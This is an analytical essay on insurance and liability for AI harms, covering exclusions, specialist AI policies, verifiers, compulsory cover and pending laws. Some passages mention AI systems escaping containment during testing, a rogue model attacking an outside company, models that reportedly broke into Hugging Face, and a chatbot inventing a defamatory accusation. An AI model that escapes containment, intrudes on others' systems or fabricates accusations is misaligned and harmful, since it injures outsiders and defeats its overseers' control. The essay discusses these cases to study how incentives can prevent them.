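Insurers have not agreed on what AI is. Berkley adapted a definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and an ordinary statistical model might meet it, according to Gale (2025), in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*. Cincinnati Financial began with the same definition but added words that seem to limit it to generative AI. Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". Philadelphia Insurance, in a filing it later withdrew, defined generative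 AI as the content that an AI tool produces, not the tool. Some filings from 2026 name autonomous agents as well as language models and image generators, as Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* notes. (Big "I" is an association of independent insurance agents.)

Whether a claim is covered can depend on how the exclusion defines AI. An exclusion for generative AI won't necessarily apply to a program that only scores job applicants, even if its scores are biased, but Berkley's exclusion almost certainly would.

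### How many policies have changed?

An exclusion goes through four stages. Verisk or an insurer writes the form, the insurer files it with a state, the state approves it or lets it take effect, and the insurer attaches it to a customer's policy, usually at renewal. Customers lose cover only at the last stage, which is also the only one for which nobody has published a count.

| Figure | What it counts | Stage |
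|---|---|---|
| More than 60 | Property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026 | Filed |
| More than 80% | Share of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries that state regulators had approved by April 2026 | Approved |
| 4,078 | State-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026 | Filed |
| 2,369 | Those of the 4,078 records already in force | Available for the insurer to use in that state |
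| No published figure | Policies with an AI exclusion | Attached |

The first two figures come from CSIS, which took the second from the news site The Information. The approval rate shows that regulators rarely rejected requests, but not how many customers are affected. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, though they may have received more than other states.

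The other two come from a review by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the review, which found records in 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none in mid-2025, with monthly filings peaking at 413 by February. An insurer that filed one form in all 50 places would account for 50 records, so the 2,369 records could represent as few as 48 nationwide filings, each of which might end up on 100,000 policies or on none.

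A later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), uses the same 2,369 records. Its headline describes them as policies, which the data don't support.

Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write its AI exclusion forms, said in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption in most kinds of policy, but said some insurers might hold back because a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell when nearly every business uses AI. A founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use Verisk's exclusions immediately, but nothing published so far confirms this.

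CSIS also illustrates insurers' retreat with a table that is useful for finding gaps in cover but can't show how much cover companies have lost. The table, which the Geneva Association adapted from the broker Aon, compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But most companies hold several policies because each covers different things. A cyber policy that excludes discrimination in hiring, for example, doesn't indicate a retreat if the employer's employment practices policy covers it. The table also dates from October 2025, before Verisk's forms took effect.

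### A chatbot defames a customer

Suppose the retailer's chatbot falsely tells a shopper that another customer, a local builder, has been caught using stolen cards. The builder hears about it and sues the retailer, which faces $80,000 in legal fees and a $120,000 settlement.

Under an old general liability policy, the insurer would probably pay. Standard US policies cover personal and advertising injury, which includes libel and slander. Old policies do not distinguish between words an employee wrote and words a program produced. The insurer would normally pay for the retailer's lawyers too.

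If the insurer had attached CG 40 47 or CG 40 48, it would refuse the claim, and the retailer would have to pay the whole $200,000 itself. CG 35 08 would make no difference, because it applies only to products and completed operations cover, which doesn't extend to defamation. The retailer's cyber policy probably wouldn't cover the claim. A white paper by Gallagher Re, MIT and Testudo found that cyber insurance doesn't cover defamation by an AI system, according to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence.

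Testudo's AI policy covers defamation, libel and slander caused by AI output, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. It covers only claims made while the policy is in force, so the retailer could lose cover if it cancelled the policy before the builder sued. Armilla's AI policy does not cover bodily injury or property damage, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance*. If a retailer had Armilla's policy and a general policy with the CG 40 47 exclusion, neither would cover a claim by the shopper who breathed the fumes.

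The builder's case is easy to classify because the chatbot made up the accusation. Small changes would make it much harder to say whether the injury arose "out of" generative AI:

- An employee typed the false accusation into the builder's file, and the chatbot repeated it. The retailer could say that the employee caused the injury, and the insurer that nobody would have heard the accusation without the chatbot.
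- The chatbot drafted the message, and an employee read it and sent it. The insurer could point to the draft, the retailer to the employee's decision.
- An employee wrote the message and used AI only to correct the grammar. The false statement had nothing to do with AI, but an insurer might still try to use the exclusion.
- The chatbot chose from 200 answers that employees had written in advance. It might not count as generative AI at all, since it arguably didn't create the response.

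CG 40 47 sets no minimum for how much AI must have contributed to a claim. Trades Coverage's head of research gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, written for policyholders, argues that courts should read exclusions narrowly and give words their ordinary meaning. It advises policyholders to negotiate an exception for incidental use of AI. There was no leading court case on the new exclusions by July 2026, and in December *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) still described coverage disputes as yet to come.

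The outcome may also depend on how the builder's lawyer describes the claim. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* explains that the legal nature of a claim usually determines which policy applies, so the same mistake could fall under different policies, or under none. An allegation of AI use is enough to trigger Berkley's exclusion, so a lawyer who wants the defendant to have insurance money available has a reason to leave AI out of the complaint. That would make AI losses even harder to find in insurers' records.

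### Who sells AI cover?

| Seller | Cover since | What it insures | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | 2018 | An AI system performing worse than promised | Munich Re and the customer agree on a measure and a threshold, with a limit for each guarantee |
| Armilla | April 2025 | Underperformance, invented facts and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC | July 2025 | Invented facts, intellectual property infringement and data leaks by AI agents | Up to $50 million, linked to an AIUC-1 audit |
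| Testudo | January 2026 | Claims over generative AI, including financial loss, defamation, copyright and injury | For businesses that use other companies' AI, not for those that sell it |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | March 2026 | AI liability of small businesses | Small businesses only |
| CFC | June 2026 | AI losses, named expressly in seven of its product lines | Part of those products, not a separate policy |

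Unlike ordinary liability insurance, Munich Re's product backs a promise that an AI company makes to its customers, for example that its invoice-reading tool will be right 99% of the time. If accuracy falls to 97%, the company compensates its customers and Munich Re covers the cost. The premium rises with use, which gives Munich Re the exposure data that most insurers lack.

Some insurers have added AI to existing policies. AXA XL did so in October 2024, but only for companies that develop or run their own generative models, not for users of services such as ChatGPT. Testudo insures those users instead. Other additions cover less than they seem to. QBE agreed to cover fines under the EU's AI Act, but only up to 2.5% of the policy limit. That is €250,000 on a €10 million policy, while the largest fines can exceed €35 million. Chubb covers certain AI incidents but not events that could affect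 many customers at once.

Insurers also set different conditions for cover. AIUC requires an audit, and underwriters at the insurer Beazley ask customers how they manage their AI before offering cover. Testudo promised customers that its policy would not involve invasive, time-consuming audits. It gives them reports on their exposure and monitors AI lawsuits, which may help them avoid being sued but does little to stop a chatbot from inventing accusations.

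CSIS calls these products "boutique", with limits that reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer. In August 2026 Rosanes reported that no "admitted" product filled the gap the exclusions left for contractors. An admitted insurer has a state licence, and if it fails, a state guarantee fund usually pays at least part of its customers' claims. By contrast, when ISO addressed cyber risk in its standard general liability policy, customers could already buy separate cyber insurance.

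In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries, more than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But saying this in a survey doesn't commit them to buying it. In November 2026, Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI, said that most companies had not bought AI-specific policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

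### Fifty-five threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues conducted the broadest survey of the market, comparing 55 threats, from invented facts to hijacked agents, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations using public material.

| Code | Combinations | Share of those with a public position |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
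| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | |

Leung and colleagues describe the 52.7% as an upper limit and say that it measures what insurers claim in public, not what they would pay. If an insurer's website listed hallucination as covered, the coders counted it as covered, even though the contract might be narrower. A stricter count based on the contracts would find much less cover, so the figure doesn't show that insurers cover most AI risks.

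The choice of products also affects the result. Fourteen of the 26 are AI policies or additions that offer cover, and only six are exclusions. All three Verisk forms share one entry, although any US insurer that uses ISO's forms can adopt them. Leung and colleagues counted only the threats that the published wording directly names, so they coded that entry as excluding just three threats, compared with 39 for Berkley's exclusion. If they had weighted each product by its number of customers, exclusions and silent policies might well have outweighed the products that offer cover.

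The coding is more useful for comparing specialists. In their public material, AIUC claims to cover 44 of the 55 threats and Armilla 30, compared with 12 for Munich Re, which makes a narrower and more precise promise. A companion study compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, for which the study found no incidents, but only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift insurance may still be worthwhile, because a system that slowly becomes less accurate is much less likely to make the news than a $25 million fraud.

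None of the AI policies has a published claims history that could show whether its price is right. When Leung and colleagues wrote, Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two policy years.

### Retreat, or the start of a proper market?

An insurer that excludes AI loses nothing when a customer's chatbot injures someone, so it has no financial reason to make the chatbot safer. Car insurers are much less free to withdraw, because nearly every state requires drivers to carry liability cover.

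But silent cover probably did very little for safety. An insurer that doesn't know its customer uses AI can't inspect the system or reward precautions. In Trout's model, the insurer's efforts don't reduce losses (R is zero), while the cover may still make customers less careful (M is positive). Removing the cover could make the retailer check its chatbot's answers more often. It would not make a firm more careful if the firm could never pay a large claim anyway, and people injured by such a firm might get nothing.

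The exclusions could do more harm in the long run, because an insurer that has already excluded AI won't learn from paying large AI claims. Insurers began to take terrorism seriously after September 11, and cyber insurers asked more of their customers after the wave of ransomware claims.

Verisk's Joe Lam defends exclusions, saying that without them underwriters might "walk away from the risk" altogether. Suppose an insurer would charge the retailer $2,000 a year for its ordinary risks but thinks AI could add anything from $50 to $2,000. Without an exclusion, it might charge $4,000 or turn the retailer down. With one, it can sell the ordinary cover for $2,000, and a specialist insurer that understands chatbots can price the AI risk and attach conditions.

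Cyber insurance developed in roughly this way, but CSIS estimates that it took about 20 years, and the resulting market has a poor record on security. Separate AI policies may also suffer from adverse selection, which silent cover largely avoided because it came with every general policy.

An insurer could also use an approved exclusion to bargain, for example by offering to leave CG 40 47 off the retailer's policy if an employee reviews every accusation of fraud before the chatbot repeats it. Lam says insurers value the forms because they give underwriters flexibility, which fits this use, though he doesn't give an example. An exclusion that customers could avoid by taking precautions would encourage safety even if nobody bought a separate AI policy.

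The first reading fits insurers' filings better, because many insurers have sought permission to exclude AI and few sell explicit cover. The case for exclusions rests on a market that is still small and in which insurers only sometimes ask for better safeguards. But there is also no direct evidence that exclusions have made AI less safe.

### What evidence would settle it?

Leung and colleagues expect exclusions and explicit cover to grow together while silent cover shrinks. That pattern would confirm their account of the market, but it wouldn't show whether customers had become safer. To learn that, we would need to know what happens to companies after they lose silent cover.

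State regulators could collect much of this information by asking insurers, for each renewal, whether they attached an AI exclusion, whether they offered to remove it in return for precautions, and whether the customer has AI cover elsewhere. If most customers who lost silent cover bought a policy with real conditions within a year or two, the exclusions would look like the start of a proper market. Insurers would seem to be retreating from AI risk if most of those customers bought nothing, or bought policies from insurers that asked only about their revenue.

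Measuring safety would require comparing similar businesses. Researchers could follow three groups of retailers with chatbots: those that still have silent cover, those that lost it and bought nothing, and those that replaced it with an AI policy. They would give all the chatbots the same test and count complaints per million conversations. Insurance claims would be a poor measure because the second group has no insurer to send them to.

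Careful retailers may be more likely to buy AI policies, so comparing retailers with and without them could give insurers too much credit. Researchers could partly solve this by using differences in when states approved exclusions. If one state let an insurer use the CG 40 47 exclusion in January and a neighbouring state did not until the autumn, similar retailers would have lost cover at different times for reasons unrelated to how careful they were. Researchers would still have to check that the insurer added the exclusion to its policies in the first state.

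If the retailers that lost cover and bought no replacement became more careful than those that kept it, silent cover had been encouraging carelessness. If the retailers that bought AI policies improved even more, the policies' conditions were probably helping. If they improved no more than the retailers without insurance, the new policies would be paying for AI's mistakes without preventing them.

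## Who would pay for shared AI tests, and why would developers respond?

Insurers that exclude AI from their policies have no reason to help pay for testing it. Those that still cover it gain when AI becomes safer, but each would rather the others paid.

Suppose ten insurers of equal size cover retailers that use AI payment agents. A shared programme to test the agents would cost $10 million a year and cut the insurers' claims by $30 million, or $3 million each. No insurer would pay for it alone. If all ten share the cost, each pays $1 million and gains $2 million overall, but an insurer that refuses to pay gains $3 million if the others still fund the programme. The programme could survive six refusals, because the remaining four insurers would each pay $2.5 million to save $3 million. After a seventh, the remaining three would lose money on it. An insurer that excludes losses caused by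 the agents from its policies would also have no reason to pay, so exclusions would reduce the number of funders just as refusals do.

The problem shrinks when one insurer dominates the market. An insurer with 40% of these customers would save $12 million and could sensibly pay for the whole programme alone.

Even the $3 million might not last, because competing insurers tend to pass lower claims on as lower premiums. Trout expects them to gain in other ways, since cheaper policies attract more customers and steadier claims let an insurer hold less capital. But a business that has become safer may decide it no longer needs insurance. Compulsory insurance removes that risk, as it did for car insurers.

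IIHS made insurers less tempted to refuse to pay by giving its members something outsiders could not get, above all pooled loss data. An AI institute could do the same. Insurers already have some practice at this, since Trout names two bodies, PERILS and CyberAcuView, that have begun to pool data on losses from cyberattacks. Existing AI tests get their money from sources other than insurers. For example, none of the four backers that MLCommons announced for its assurance programme is an insurer. MLCommons also can't make anyone take its tests.

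Fire insurers funded shared safety testing long before car insurers did. In 1894, their underwriters backed the electrical testing bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), and in 1896 they founded the National Fire Protection Association. The association writes model safety codes, which have no legal force until a state or city adopts them. CSIS says most do, partly because insurers grade each community on how strictly it enforces its code and base their prices on that grade.

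### Customers who insist on a certificate

A published test has no effect unless developers care about the result. Business customers are the most likely to make them care, because companies routinely refuse to buy from a supplier that can't show it is insured. Trout sees this as the main reason start-ups now sell AI insurance. A young company selling a payment agent has no reputation, so a certificate or proof of insurance reassures retailers that can't judge the software.

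If retailers wanted only certified agents, model developers would face pressure too, because the firms that make agents would avoid models that kept failing the test. This should work fairly well for misdirected payments, which cost the retailer money.

Customer demand gives developers much less reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Suppose one developer spends heavily to stop its models from escaping during testing, while another spends the same amount to make its models read invoices more accurately. A retailer using the models will notice only the second improvement. Weil gives the example of a rogue model that attacks a company that is neither its developer nor its user. Customers have little reason to pay more to prevent such an attack, even if they disapprove of it.

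A retailer would care more if a court could make it pay for harm the model did to others. But the retailer would be liable only for what its own agent does, not for a model that escapes from the developer's computers before going on sale.

### Insurers who refuse cover

CSIS uses the example of Iranian oil to show that refusing insurance can stop an industry. In 2012, the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly every major oil port requires ships to have liability insurance for spills and collisions, so shipowners turned the cargoes down and Iran's exports fell sharply.

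The insurers' refusal was powerful because the ports turned away uninsured ships. Frontier developers face no such barrier. OpenAI sells its models around the world even though its insurance covers far less than it could owe.

The largest developers can also insure themselves through a captive, an insurer that they own. Google and Microsoft already have captives for other risks. The parent still bears its own losses, so this creates little moral hazard. But a captive is unlikely to refuse to cover its parent or to slow it down. In Trout's model, M and R are both close to zero, and the original distortions, D, remain.

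Outside pressure on a captive to limit its risks is also weak. An ordinary insurer that takes foolish risks may get a worse credit rating and lose customers. A captive's only customer is its parent, so Trout expects it to ignore a downgrade if the parent wants to take more risk. A reinsurer could still set conditions for selling protection to a captive, but only for the part of the risk that the captive passes on.

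If neither customers nor insurers can influence a developer, the law can, by requiring an outside check, requiring insurance, or making the developer pay for the harm it causes. Weil and the supporters of licensed verifiers disagree mainly about who should do the checking.

### Who should choose the tester?

The law professor Gillian Hadfield calls the idea of licensed verifiers "regulatory markets". As Weil describes it, government would choose the safety outcomes and license private regulators, and AI developers would have to pay one of them for oversight. These private regulators are usually called independent verification organizations. Dean Ball, who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, calls his version "private governance". Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned the idea into model legislation.

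Their supporters point out that government officials understand frontier models less well than the developers do, and that a law passed this year may not fit next year's models. A specialist verifier can hire people who know the technology and update its tests without waiting for a new law. If several verifiers compete, they also have a reason to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's goals.

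Weil objects that under the existing proposals, the developer would typically choose and pay the verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling securities could shop around for a favourable rating, which put pressure on rating agencies to be lenient. A verifier that gives a frontier developer a failing result could likewise lose one of its few possible clients.

An insurer that judges a developer too leniently loses money, whereas a verifier that made the same mistake would keep its fee. Suppose an insurer promises to pay up to $300 million and judges that a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a loss that large, so it charges $6 million a year plus expenses. If the true chance is 5%, the insurer should have charged $15 million plus expenses, and it loses an average of $9 million a year.

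Supporters of verifiers answer that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that is too lenient. Weil replies that this would require officials who can second-guess technical judgments, and that a government with such officials would have less need of verifiers. This reply may hold for frontier AI, because there are so few developers that checking the verifiers properly might take almost as much expertise as checking the developers. It would be too strong in most industries, where a few inspectors can recheck a sample of other people's work.

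Supporters also point to UL, whose mark assures buyers that a product is safe even though manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil replies that UL earned its reputation in the decades when it answered to fire insurers, who backed the laboratory because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers later took over the payments, and Weil thinks this still works because the person buying a toaster is usually the one it might hurt.

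| Tester | Who chooses it | Who pays | What leniency costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating agency before 2008 | The company selling the security | The same company | The agency's reputation |
| Licensed verifier | Usually the developer | The developer | The verifier's reputation and perhaps its licence |
| UL in its early decades | Fire insurers | Fire insurers | More fire claims for the insurers |
| UL today | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Buyers' trust in the mark |
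| Developer's insurer | The developer | The developer, through its premium | Claims up to the policy limit |
| IIHS | Car insurers | Car insurers | More injury claims, and buyers' trust in the ratings |

Unlike IIHS, Weil's insurer would be chosen by the developer, which would probably pick whichever qualified insurer offered the lowest premium. That may be the insurer that most underestimates the danger. In the example, the insurer that charges too little still has a 60% chance of going ten years without a claim, and during that time it could take customers from more careful rivals. Trout expects insurers entering a new market to underprice on purpose, to win customers and collect claims data. An insurer's money at stake is a stronger incentive than a verifier's reputation, but when losses are rare, they may come too late to keep the insurer strict.

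The two ideas can also work together. CSIS wants governments to license verifiers so that insurers can find out what their customers are doing, and Weil would let an insurer hire an independent firm to do the evaluation. The firm would answer to a company that loses money if the evaluation is wrong. A law could require all insurers that cover AI to choose the firm jointly, which would be closer to how IIHS works.

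### Two ways to make insurance compulsory

Trout compares two laws that would require AI companies to carry liability insurance, and thinks the first would achieve almost nothing.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | The few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, including small, frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
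| Required cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for the named catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure |
| Captives | Allowed | Barred if they insure only their parent |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum rating | A high rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best |

Under the broad law, Trout expects several specialist insurers to compete for customers. They would exclude catastrophes, do a little research and wait for claims data before working out what to charge. Because their exposure would be spread over many small policies, they would have little reason to inspect any customer closely. The largest developers would use their captives. The law would at least speed up the move from silent cover to explicit AI policies, so businesses would know whether they were covered.

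The narrow law would create demand for cover that hardly anyone sells. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, but Trout estimates that catastrophe cover would cost 6% to 10%, so each developer would pay $120 million to $200 million a year for a $2 billion policy. A law that required such a policy without ensuring that someone would sell it could halt frontier development, which Trout calls a pyrrhic victory.

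Trout's preferred solution is for the developers to form a mutual, an insurer they would own together. It would return any surplus to them, so cover would cost less. It could also borrow engineers from its members, as the nuclear industry has done, to gain expertise that insurers lack. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would want the others to be careful, but no single member would control the board. The federal McCarran-Ferguson Act already exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, though it would not let the mutual shut out a rival arbitrarily.

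A new mutual would need a lot of money at the start. If five developers each paid $150 million, it would have $750 million after a year, and a single $2 billion claim would leave it $1.25 billion short. The members would have to promise another $250 million each, or the mutual would have to find reinsurers willing to take the risk.

If the developers wouldn't co-operate, regulators could make insurers cover them through a joint underwriting association, a pool in which many insurers share a risk that none wants to take on alone. Trout bases this idea on the nuclear liability pool. He expects such a pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent losses, so the threat of one might persuade developers to form the mutual.

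Either body would probably be the only seller of this cover, so no rivals would benefit from research it paid for. That would solve the funding problem for some tests. Trout cites studies, including one of public housing insurers in Switzerland, in which monopoly insurers invested more in preventing losses. But an insurer that covered only catastrophes would have no reason to test how accurately a payment agent reads invoices, so the retailers' insurers would still have to fund that test themselves.

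A mutual of frontier developers also has a weakness that Trout plays down. Its members would watch one another, but they might all prefer rules that didn't slow them down. The nuclear operators' mutual works alongside a federal regulator that can close a plant.

### Why liability has to come first

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, object to treating insurance as a substitute for liability, because liability insurers pay only when the law holds their customers responsible. Suppose the law required every frontier developer to carry $2 billion of cover, but courts never held a developer responsible when its model broke into another company's computers. Insurers would expect no claims for break-ins, so they would charge almost nothing for that risk and have no reason to check how well developers contain their models.

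Weil and Arnold are just as wary of safe harbours, laws that protect a company from lawsuits if it meets certain standards. A developer that can be sued gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, but a safe harbour would mostly reward the precautions its standards require, and nobody yet knows which those should be. Weil and Arnold would let businesses divide liability among themselves by contract, except for harm to outsiders, who never agreed to the contract.

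Car insurance fits this argument. According to Weil, insurers support IIHS's tests of pedestrian braking because they pay when their customers injure people outside the car. But crashworthiness ratings influenced carmakers through buyers rather than courts, and a public AI test could influence developers the same way without any change in liability law, at least where their customers care about the result.

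### Negligence or strict liability?

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability it pays for the harm regardless of how careful it was. A well-known formula from Judge Learned Hand says that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and L is the size of the harm. Say that better containment would cost $3 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $500 million loss from 2% to 1%. Then P × L is $5 million, which is more than $3 million, so a developer that went without it would be negligent.

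Trout writes that in practice courts mostly compare a company with the rest of its industry. If no developer uses the better containment, a developer without it will probably win in court and its insurer will pay nothing, so the insurer saves nothing by promoting the precaution. It could lose money by doing so, because once some developers adopted better containment, courts might find the others negligent. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for the harm whether or not the developer was negligent, so spending $3 million to save $5 million makes sense.

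Trout concludes that under negligence, insurers will help laggards catch up with the industry standard but have less reason to raise it. The problem is worst for an insurer that covers the whole industry, because a higher standard could increase claims against many of its customers at once. The choice of liability rule is therefore especially important for Trout's own proposal, a mutual or pool with a monopoly. It would have the strongest reason to fund safety research under strict liability, and possibly a reason to avoid it under negligence. Trout adds that other factors matter too. For example, insurers have less to fear from a falling risk when the law guarantees demand for cover.

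The tort scholar Mark Geistfeld objects that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, whose abstract appears in a post by the law professor Robinette, he points out that many accident victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. If a company must also insure against the same injuries, people pay for cover twice, the second time through higher prices. If strict liability prevented $2 million of injuries a year but added $3 million a year to the cost of insurance, customers would be safer but $1 million a year worse off overall.

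This is a serious objection to strict liability for every AI product. It is weaker against Trout's proposal, which would apply strict liability only to certain catastrophes and so duplicate much less insurance. Geistfeld's argument also assumes that the people the rule protects pay for it through higher prices, but a company attacked by a model it never bought would be protected without paying the higher price.

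### What the law requires so far

| Measure | Status | Outside check | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers | No safe harbour in Weil's account |
| Connecticut's AI law | Enacted in spring 2026 | A pilot with up to five approved verifiers | Certification helps a company in court but is not a complete shield |
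| California's SB 813 | Failed in the 2026 session | A private body accredited by the attorney general | Would have shielded developers that met its standards |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | The audit is a separate duty |

Illinois was the first state to require such audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Virginia has told a state commission to study licensed verifiers.

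The FRONTIER Act would apply nationwide. Its requirements depend on the developer's size and include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state ones, so the bill could affect what states such as Illinois may require. Weil would amend it to tie verification to insurance. In September 2026 OpenAI backed parts of the bill, including the audits, the first time it had supported a federal requirement of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

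Others want a stricter bill. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for new wording on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight will begin too late unless developers keep records as they work and the verifiers are truly independent. An auditor who arrives a year later can't easily reconstruct why a developer decided a model was safe to test.

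The bill's prospects are uncertain. It went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for strong AI regulation among members of the new Congress, but notes that any bill would have to survive a veto by a president whose administration prefers light regulation.

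The EU has done more about liability. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, and counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective. Only individuals can claim compensation, so the directive would not help a supplier company whose payment went to a stranger.

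### Would private rule-makers have too much power?

Voters don't choose insurers, and state regulators mostly check whether insurers are solvent and treat customers fairly, not whether their safety rules serve the public. CSIS accepts that this is uncomfortable, but argues that insurers could keep pace with the technology, while Congress debated cybersecurity for decades and passed only narrow laws. Speed is a weak defence given cyber insurers' poor record on security. Fire codes offer a better answer, because experts backed by insurers write them but elected governments decide whether to make them law.

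Insurers might also use their influence to weaken liability, since they pay less in claims when they win lawsuits or get the law changed. Trout gives three reasons not to worry too much about this: lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and a study of US liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. The study is the strongest of the three reasons. Larger awards could instead give insurers another reason to lobby. And a mutual would lobby on behalf of the frontier developers that own it, which are much richer and more united than an ordinary insurer's customers.

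If private bodies do all the checking, governments may never learn to do it themselves. Trout calls this a very warranted concern, but replies that private rules can support public ones, as when insurers promoted the airbag and then lobbied for a law requiring it. The threat of government action can also keep private regulators honest. Weil says one advantage of relying on insurers is that officials could oversee them without knowing which models are safe. But Weil also wants public oversight of the extreme risks that premiums leave out, and officials would need that knowledge to provide it.

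Compulsory insurance could ruin small developers. A premium of $150 million is 1.5% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 75% for one that earns $200 million. Trout would apply the rule only to frontier developers, or let the required cover grow with a company's activity. Barring captives would also help smaller companies, because their richest rivals would have to join the same pool instead of leaving them to buy expensive cover alone. Weil argues that the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium. That is fair when the premium reflects the danger, but much of an early premium would be a charge for uncertainty. A small company with few records and no claims history might pay a higher charge than a large one that is more dangerous.
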